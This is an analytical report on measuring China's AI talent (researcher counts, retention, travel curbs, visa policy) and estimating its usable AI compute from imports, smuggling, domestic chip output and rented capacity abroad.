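Ten years ago, most of China's best AI graduates left the country. MacroPolo (2019) estimated that about three-quarters of the 2,800 Chinese researchers who had published at NeurIPS over the previous decade were working abroad, 85% of them in the United States. Of the 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors sampled for MacroPolo's first Global AI Talent Tracker, 29% had a first degree from China but only 11% worked there, while 59% worked at American institutions.

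The second tracker, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered 867 authors from NeurIPS 2022, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The share with a first degree from China had risen to 47%. Researchers everywhere had also become less mobile, with 42% working outside their home country, down 13 points in three years.

Two groups have continued the series. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the larger study, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. They started with all 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and traced the roughly 10,000 who had entered a full career history on OpenReview, the conference's submission site, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reported that 40.6%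 worked in China and 34.2% in the United States, compared with 27.1% and 46.4% in 2022.

The Economist had already applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found 37% of them in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones. Ma and Yang have a larger sample, but they lost about 60% of the authors because their histories were incomplete, and their country shares will be skewed if researchers in one country fill in the form more carefully than those in another. The two studies agree closely on retention. Among authors with a first degree from China, 69% worked there according to Ma and Yang and 68% according to The Economist, up from 57% or 58% in 2022. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, this is probably the most reliable figure in the field.

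China's share of authors can grow without researchers leaving the United States, because the conference itself has grown. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. At the 4.7 authors per paper in MacroPolo's sample, there were at most about 12,500 authors in 2022. If Ma and Yang's shares hold for all authors, the number working in the United States rose from under 5,800 to about 8,800, and the number in China at least tripled, to about 10,400.

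China's lead is much larger among all active AI researchers. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage, the data firm Digital Science counted 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States. Students make up 47% of China's total and about 30% in the West, so leaving them out would cut China's lead from about 3.6:1 to about 2.8:1.

The method of giving credit matters too. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) described a viral chart of papers at ICLR, another leading conference, in April 2026. Its maker, the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy, gave every institution on a paper a full point. A paper by four Chinese universities therefore earned China four points. When he split one point among each paper's institutions instead, China's lead vanished. (Part of the fall may come from the totals, since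 the first set of shares covers only the top 50 institutions.)

| What the analyst counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI researchers (Digital Science) | 51,000 | 14,000 |
| Traced authors at NeurIPS 2025 (Ma and Yang) | 41% | 34% |
| Authors of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers (The Economist) | 37% | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 papers, a full point per institution | 44% | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 papers, one point split per paper | 28.1% | 28.3% |

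An official who hears that China has "more AI talent" should therefore ask which row the speaker means. None of the rows measures the staff of the companies that build frontier models, who matter most for predicting the next frontier model.

Publication habits also distort all of these counts. The Economist pointed out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's open-source culture encourages publishing, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. An American who moves from Stanford to OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the next count, and the American share falls although nobody has left the country. Some of China's gain since 2022 probably comes from this, but nobody has measured how much. (Chinese researchers could go quiet too, and a later section deals with missing publications as a sign of secret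 work.)

### Those who stayed and those who went home

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true retention rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. Even the low end is high for a period of visa delays, pandemic travel bans and espionage prosecutions.

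This fits with China's growing share because most of China's gain came from people who never left. A group fixed in 2019 doesn't include anyone who finished a degree in 2023 and took a job in Hangzhou. Returns have also increased, though from a low base. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had gone back to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

Zegart and Johnston reached a gloomier view of American retention by starting at the other end. In Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, they took all 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. They found affiliations for 201 of them:

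- 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations.
- 49 (24%) had had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year.
- Of the 9 who had spent five or more years in the United States, 3 still had an American affiliation.

They concluded that American universities act as stepping stones for researchers who then take their skills to China. Data on DeepSeek's authors can't show whether researchers generally stay in the United States, for the same reason as with the laboratory in country A. The 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in the United States had little chance of appearing on a DeepSeek paper.

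The study also seems to have mixed people up. The American affiliations it lists for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, the MD Anderson Cancer Center and Boston Children's Hospital. It credits one author with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist has the same name. It lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, though his publicly known career, at a university and then a hedge fund in Hangzhou, is entirely Chinese. OpenAlex most likely merged the records of people with the same name. Such errors mostly add foreign experience that the engineers never had, so the study probably underestimates the share who trained only in China, which it puts at over half. The Economist's finding that none of the core contributors to R1 held a degree from outside China supports this. The study's figures on who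 returned from America are much less reliable.

Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two more papers, including the one on V4. The pool grew to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had worked or studied only in China, and 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up there. The median author's citations rose from 249 to 681, but Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the increase to the fame of DeepSeek's own 2025 papers, so it is weak evidence of how experienced the new recruits were.

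In 2025, 31 people had worked on all five papers. According to the update, 31 people had worked on all seven by 2026. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. This suggests that DeepSeek kept its core team through a year when its Chinese competitors wanted to hire its members, though a company can credit people who have left. Luo Fuli, one of the 31, announced in November 2025 that she had joined the phone maker Xiaomi. To tell whether a team is breaking up, an analyst has to check each person's current employer.

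### Russia's losses

Russia, by contrast, lost large numbers of technical workers within months of invading Ukraine in February 2022. That December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the IT workforce, were abroad, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. Independent data gave a similar figure for the departures, which a minister has reasons to play down. In *Digital traces of brain drain* (2023), Johannes Wachs checked the locations that very active programmers listed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By November 2022, 11.1% of those who had been in Russia in early 2021 listed a new country, compared with 2.8% in similar countries nearby. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

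Another 13.2% of the Russian programmers had hidden their location, compared with 2.4% elsewhere. Some had presumably left and others had stayed but grown cautious, so the true loss could be well above 11%. Location data can therefore be least complete in the situations analysts most want to measure.

Departures are better evidence of weakness in Russia than in China because Russia has far fewer people to replace those who leave. Russia accounts for well under 1% of the researchers in The Economist's ranking of countries. If a few dozen specialists leave, whole subjects can disappear from Russian universities, while the same loss would barely change China's totals. But not all the programmers who leave Russia are AI researchers, and its use of AI in drones depends more on engineers who can adapt existing models than on researchers who publish at conferences. The exodus therefore makes a Russian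 frontier model less likely, but it provides little evidence about how well Russia can use AI in combat.

### Travel limits, recruitment and visas

China has started to control its AI researchers' movements directly. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's coverage, reported that by late September the limits had spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. It added that officials had grown more worried about losing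 technology and people after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

These reports rest on anonymous sources, but Beijing has also published rules. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that since 15 September, officials have been able to stop people from leaving China if they endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the paper's news agency that outsiders will not know how widely the rules apply until there are cases.

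The limits are strong evidence that Chinese officials see these people as a strategic asset, but almost no evidence of how good their models are. A government would guard such people whether it was about to take the lead or afraid of falling further behind.

China's controls on researchers leaving the country also make retention figures less informative. Until recently, a researcher who stayed had probably chosen to, so rising retention suggested that Chinese laboratories had become attractive places to work. From 2026, some of those who stay will have had no choice. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that the limits may force specialists with global ambitions to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers. An assessor could therefore watch for more departures among new graduates as a sign that the controls are backfiring.

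China also tries to attract researchers through the Qiming Plan, a state recruitment programme that offers those who return more than 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* found that Chinese firms including Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had stands at NeurIPS to recruit graduates of American universities who might return home.

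China has had far less success with foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had come from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China's workforce therefore depends almost entirely on Chinese people, but the supply is large. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, found that China produced more bachelor's and doctoral graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, and that its numbers were growing faster.

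American policy also affects these counts. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main work permit for skilled foreigners. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates in the United States, so such measures affect a large part of the workforce. They also raise China's retention figures even if conditions in China have not improved, so an assessor who credits the whole rise to Beijing's policies will overestimate their effect.

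### How far a headcount predicts capability

A few researchers can matter far more than the total number. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023. His move changes the retention rate by only one percentage point, but his company made Kimi K3, the model that analysts debated throughout the summer of 2026. Likewise, DeepSeek named only 18 of the 194 people on its R1 paper as core contributors.

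But it's hard to identify such people in advance. In 2019 Yang was one of a hundred promising young researchers. Tracking where researchers move also doesn't show where their ideas go. He Kaiming and his colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing developed ResNet, a way of building very deep networks that nearly all of today's models use. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind, so a talent count would record him as a loss for China, even though he published ResNet and everyone can use it.

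An assessor can keep two sets of records. One covers the total number of researchers, including new domestic graduates, and changes slowly enough to update once a year. The other follows a few hundred named people, such as core contributors and senior staff hired from American companies, and needs checking about once a month. The second set would show if half of DeepSeek's core team left for an unknown company, which would be one of the year's most important events but wouldn't change the totals.

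Based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, an analyst could write that China very likely has enough skilled researchers to keep building models near the frontier without recruiting from abroad. Confidence in this judgment could be high because DeepSeek has already done something close to it, and because several counts with different flaws all show a large and growing domestic workforce. How good those models will be also depends on chips, since researchers can't test their ideas without enough of them.

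### Suspicion of researchers of Chinese origin

About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and about the same share earned it in the United States. American security officials worry that some of the Chinese-educated researchers pass secrets to China, and civil-rights groups worry about how officials treat those who don't.

David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House select committee on China in June 2026 that China runs a "highly strategic" campaign to steal Western technology through hacking, human agents, academic collaboration and investment (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). He said this had been instrumental in China's economic and military rise. Officials who share his view argue that a researcher can be a risk without being disloyal, because China's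 National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work and Beijing can put pressure on relatives at home.

John Yang, head of the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". His side can point to the record of the past decade. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, many of the prominent indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation, and in a 2021 survey 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, the programme behind many of the cases, in 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's national security division, said he had seen no sign that bias drove its decisions, but conceded that the programme had contributed to a harmful perception that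 the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

Another objection is statistical. If spies are rare, even a very good screening method will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 50,000 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States pass secrets to Beijing, and that a screening method catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the innocent. It would flag 45 spies and about 2,500 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be spies. Origin alone is a far worse test, since it flags all 50,000.

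In a study of a company's workforce, confusing an engineer with a doctor of the same name slightly changes a percentage. In a government database of key people in Chinese AI, like the one Representative Harrigan's amendment would create for military programmes, the doctor could lose a visa or a job because of the same mistake. Anyone who builds such a database needs to confirm each identity from a second source and give people a way to correct errors.

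The security officials are right that espionage happens and that some of it goes through people, which is a reason to check everyone with access to a laboratory's secrets for conduct such as undeclared foreign payments, unusual downloads of files or hidden second jobs. Counting where researchers took their degrees is a reasonable way to estimate the size of a country's workforce, but using degrees to decide whom to investigate is a bad idea and can drive away the researchers whom American laboratories most want to keep. Chinese-born researchers who had recently moved home told The Economist that they did so mainly for jobs, interesting work and family, so suspicion is only part of the explanation, though Washington does control that part.

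## Estimating how much computing power the rival can use

No government publishes a reliable count of the AI chips that Chinese companies can use, so analysts add up the ways in which those companies get them:

usable compute = (legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production + capacity rented abroad − retired chips) × share of performance achieved in practice

The chips differ greatly in speed, so the analyst first converts each type into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing performance. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, began shipping the H100 in 2022. The H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is often good enough for AI. The analyst divides each chip's peak speed by that figure, which gives about 2.5 for Nvidia's newer B200, 0.77 for the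 Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei, and 0.15 for the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. A million H20s count as 150,000 H100e.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a better measure of capacity to train models than of capacity to run them, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20's memory is so fast that Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, judged it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. A count in H100e therefore understates China's capacity to run models.

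The last factor in the formula compares each chip with an H100 in a well-run data centre. Even there, an H100 runs well below its theoretical peak, so 100% means normal performance rather than peak performance. A chip still in its crate scores zero, and one with poor software might score 60%.

### Legal imports and what Nvidia may sell

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the total because Nvidia and its competitor AMD are listed companies that publish their sales. Zakaria, using Epoch AI's sales data, estimated China's legal purchases up to April 2026 at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half came from 1.5 million H20s. Another quarter came from the H800, which Nvidia made by slowing the links between chips without slowing the chips' own calculations. Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s before Washington closed that loophole in October 2023.

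Customs data are a poorer guide. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, shows that the United States reports importing only $40 billion of chips a year, or 3% of world imports. Those imports and domestic production together account for only about half of the chips Americans use. Most of the rest enter inside finished products, and AI chips usually cross borders inside servers. United Nations figures also treat Hong Kong as separate from China, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to Shenzhen counts as an export twice.

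American policy on these sales has changed repeatedly. Washington blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after which Beijing restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. According to Forkast, the licensing rule of January 2026 covers chips with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits each operation uses. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 and qualifies. The B200 scores nearly 40,000, which is over the limit.

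US licences to export Nvidia H200 chips to China didn't lead to deliveries for months. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found only negligible shipments by mid-July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the Chinese mainland.

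Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them, but did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Washington had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), but nobody has established that they caused the halt.

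At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 60,000 to 96,000 H200s. The policy, which Washington debated for a year, therefore added perhaps 2% to the compute China can use. An assessor who counted licences instead of deliveries would have overestimated the increase several times.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is hidden, so analysts work from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Isabel Juniewicz, who led the work, examined both the supply and demand sides of the trade.

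One estimate starts by counting chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations cover about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of them. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

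The estimate of smuggled computing power depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. A simplified version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing ones and all the small cases, then subtracts a fifth for reporting errors, which leaves about 150,000 H100e. If the authorities and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch's middle assumption, the true total is about 600,000. If they detect 80% it is 190,000, and if they detect 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch based its detection rate partly on those for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured one for chip smuggling.

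Epoch's other estimate starts with the dealers. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them, and reporters have talked to dozens of dealers. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers (20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000 or more), then raised the total to account for buyers who don't use dealers. The result was 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the count of missing chips.

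The two counts agree fairly well, but they can include the same chips and they rely partly on the same reporting. Averaging them narrowed the range, which would be justified only if their errors were unrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other evidence suggests a large trade but doesn't establish its size. In customs records cited in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. At the Super Micro case's price per unit of compute, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data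 patchy and likely unreliable.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) is lower than Epoch's, mainly because Epoch assumed that smugglers had moved to newer and faster chips by 2025. Such estimates are also fragile. Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment appeared.

### Huawei's output and its memory problem

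An outsider can estimate a chipmaker's output from sales reports, or by multiplying the number of silicon wafers it uses by the number of chips that fit on each wafer and by the yield, the share of chips that work. If defects occur at random with density D, a chip with area A has no defects with probability e^(−DA), so large chips fail more often than small ones.

If 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same density of defects would leave about 18% of the 665-square-millimetre pieces of silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910C intact, but 35% of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in its newer Ascend 950. More of the smaller pieces also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get over three times as many good ones from each wafer. This is probably why Huawei made the Ascend 950's silicon smaller, even though each chip does only about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. Actual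 yields are higher than these estimates because manufacturers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and use the rest.

Memory limits Huawei even more than yield does. A fast AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. Epoch estimated Huawei's 2026 output by matching each model to the memory available for it:

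| Model | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, nearly double the 800,000 of 2025. That equals about 880,000 H100e, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. More than two-fifths of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory, so output could stall in 2027 unless Chinese suppliers or smugglers replace that memory. Epoch's estimate of the smuggled memory is especially uncertain. It infers smuggling from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, and Epoch calls the result speculative.

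The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gave a much lower estimate for Huawei, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute quoted it to the Senate Banking Committee in June (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the estimate comes to 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. It dates from October 2025, before Huawei began mass-producing a chip that doesn't need HBM, which explains at least part of the difference.

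JP Morgan estimated that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar chips in Taiwan, Tom's Hardware reported. At that pace, chips from a wafer started in June can't be used to train a model until the following year.

Huawei's Chinese competitors add about a quarter to Huawei's total. ChinaTalk counted 904,000 H100e of Chinese-designed chips up to April 2026 (range 560,000 to 1.1 million), of which Huawei made about 700,000. Alibaba's chip company came second with 70,000.

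### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, Europe or Virginia without importing them. American rules mostly allow such rentals. Fortune (2025) carried a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results back.

For about a year, Chinese companies could apparently also buy the best chips abroad. According to Feith, the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule in May 2025 without replacing it, which let Chinese firms' subsidiaries in places such as Singapore buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Any chips delivered before then are probably still in use.

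Zakaria put the total abroad at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He started from known projects, the most important being a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and used tender documents and press reports for others. He then multiplied the total from these projects by a factor to account for undiscovered ones. He asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* set only outer bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the upper bound based on the compute that American laboratories leave free.

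ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the chips abroad for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would matter if a company split one run between countries, but they matter little to engineers who carry the data to Malaysia and do the whole run there. The more important weakness of renting chips abroad is that a foreign government can cut off access to them far more easily than to chips in Shanghai.

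### Working the sum

The published figures mostly stop in early 2026, so an estimate for the end of the year needs some assumptions. The table uses these:

- Smugglers moved half as much in 2026 as Epoch estimated for 2025, because of the arrests.
- Huawei made 400,000, 880,000 or 1.4 million H100e in 2026. The low value is the top of the Institute for Progress's range, and the high value is 6% of Nvidia's output, the most that Epoch thought possible. Other Chinese makers produced a quarter as much as Huawei.
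- Capacity abroad has stayed flat, grown by half or doubled since April.
- Owners have retired about 100,000 H100e, roughly all the A100s and A800s that China bought legally up to 2023. ChinaTalk deducted nothing.

| Thousand H100e, end of 2026 | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 | 540 | 670 | Sourced, except the H200's price |
| Smuggled chips | 390 | 900 | 2,250 | Sourced to 2025, assumed for 2026 |
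| Domestic production | 1,060 | 2,000 | 2,850 | Mostly sourced |
| Used abroad | 600 | 1,540 | 3,600 | Sourced to April, growth assumed |
| Retired | −200 | −100 | −50 | Assumed |
| **Total on paper** | **2,310** | **4,880** | **9,320** | |
| Performance of smuggled chips | 70% | 85% | 100% | Assumed |
| Performance of domestic chips | 50% | 70% | 90% | Assumed |
| **Usable total** | **1,660** | **4,150** | **9,040** | |

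Legally imported and rented Nvidia chips count at 100%. Smuggled Nvidia chips count for less because Nvidia won't service them, and Huawei chips count for less because Huawei's software is less mature. In thousands of H100e, the middle column is then 440 + 900 × 0.85 + 2,000 × 0.7 + 1,540, or about 4.1 million H100e in total.

The low and high columns are too extreme to serve as a range, because those totals would occur only if every input were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the analyst can square each term's distance from its middle value, add the squares and take the square root of the sum. This gives a range of roughly 2.8 to 6.9 million. The errors aren't fully independent, but some should partly cancel out. For example, a company that can't find smuggled chips may rent chips instead.

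Capacity abroad is the largest source of uncertainty. Moving it from its low to its high estimate changes the usable total by 3 million H100e, compared with 2 million each for smuggling and domestic production and less than 0.4 million for legal imports. Part of that range comes from the assumption about growth since April; at the end of 2025, capacity abroad and smuggling were about equally uncertain. Still, an official who can fund only one new source of information should probably choose cloud companies' customer records, which already exist, over a better count of Huawei's chips.

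ChinaTalk checked its April total by working backwards from demand. Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's models needed for training and for serving users, then divided by the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment, which he assumed was 20%. He got 2.8 million H100e, the same as Zakaria's total. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Corvino considered any share from 10% to 30% possible. With demand fixed, 10% would double his estimate to 5.6 million and 30% would cut it to 1.9 million.

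China's share of the world's compute is probably shrinking even as its total grows. Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million H100e for China was about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch counted worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Growth at that rate would bring the world total to about 52 million, and China's 4.9 million would be 9% of that.

### Why the published totals conflict

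A minister who asks for China's share of the world's AI compute can get answers from 10% to 39%:

| What the source counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location (Epoch AI, 2025) | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI chips since 2022, by where they ended up (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | about 10% |
| "Intelligent computing capacity" (Chinese state institute) | 31% | 39% |

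The figures in the top row come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Epoch's researchers listed every large cluster they could find evidence for. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) and many others have since repeated the shares. The list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI compute. The researchers thought the shares were still broadly right, but Chinese companies have grown more secretive about their clusters, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound. The list also assigns clusters to countries by location, so a cluster in Virginia would count as American even if ByteDance rented half of it.

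Epoch's newer count tracks chips through customs records and adds the chips China makes itself. It doesn't depend on companies announcing their clusters, but it has the usual weaknesses of customs data. China's share is lower in this count than in the 2025 list, which is consistent with American companies having bought most of the chips sold since then.

The 39% figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, and is cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025). CAICT usually estimates a country's computing power by multiplying the number of AI servers shipped there each year by that year's average rated server speed, then adding up the results for about six years. The total includes thousands of small installations and older machines that lists of large clusters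 would leave out. It doesn't account for whether the servers can be linked together or are switched on. The figure is also at least a year old, which is a long time when yearly chip sales grow 2.5-fold.

Comparing absolute amounts is more informative. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), Chinese officials put the country's AI compute at 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the total equals about 800,000 H100 equivalents. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a later government speech that gave a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

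ChinaTalk's estimate was 1.8 million, counting only chips inside China. Chinese officials and American analysts therefore roughly agree on how much compute China has, but they disagree on how much the rest of the world has. If 1.6 million H100e were 39% of the world's total, that total would have been about 4 million. But The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch had already counted more than 15 million by January 2026.

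The agreement calls for some caution because the official total doubled in six months, while the market-research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. Officials may have broadened what they count. A total in exaflops also can't be interpreted without knowing the numerical precision, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

### From a national total to one training run

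A country can't put its whole stock of chips into one model. The chips belong to many companies, are spread across hundreds of buildings and are often in use for other work. Even in the United States, where compute is most concentrated, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A Chinese laboratory with the same share of China's 4.1 million H100e would have 410,000 to 620,000, which it would have to divide between experiments, training and serving users.

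The largest single site is a better guide to the largest possible training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100e, based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company statements and a report that 76% of the racks in the area were occupied. This is about 2% of China's usable total and 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. With equally good software, a training run that took Horinger 100 days would take Colossus 2 a week. Horinger's chips are also spread over three buildings in two zones.

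Electricity is a smaller obstacle in China than in America, but Huawei's chips need a lot of it. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. The world's AI chips average about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, based on a little over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e. China can run the less efficient chips because power is cheap in its western regions. DeepSeek plans a site of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's efficiency, the site would hold about 480,000 H100e, less than half of what Colossus 2 has, and it may not start running until late 2027.

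During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip that is waiting for data does no work. Nvidia links 72 chips so tightly that all of them can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, 384 in its current system and 8,192 in one planned for the end of 2026. In the larger system, data between distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows training, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the chips' combined speed a training run would get.

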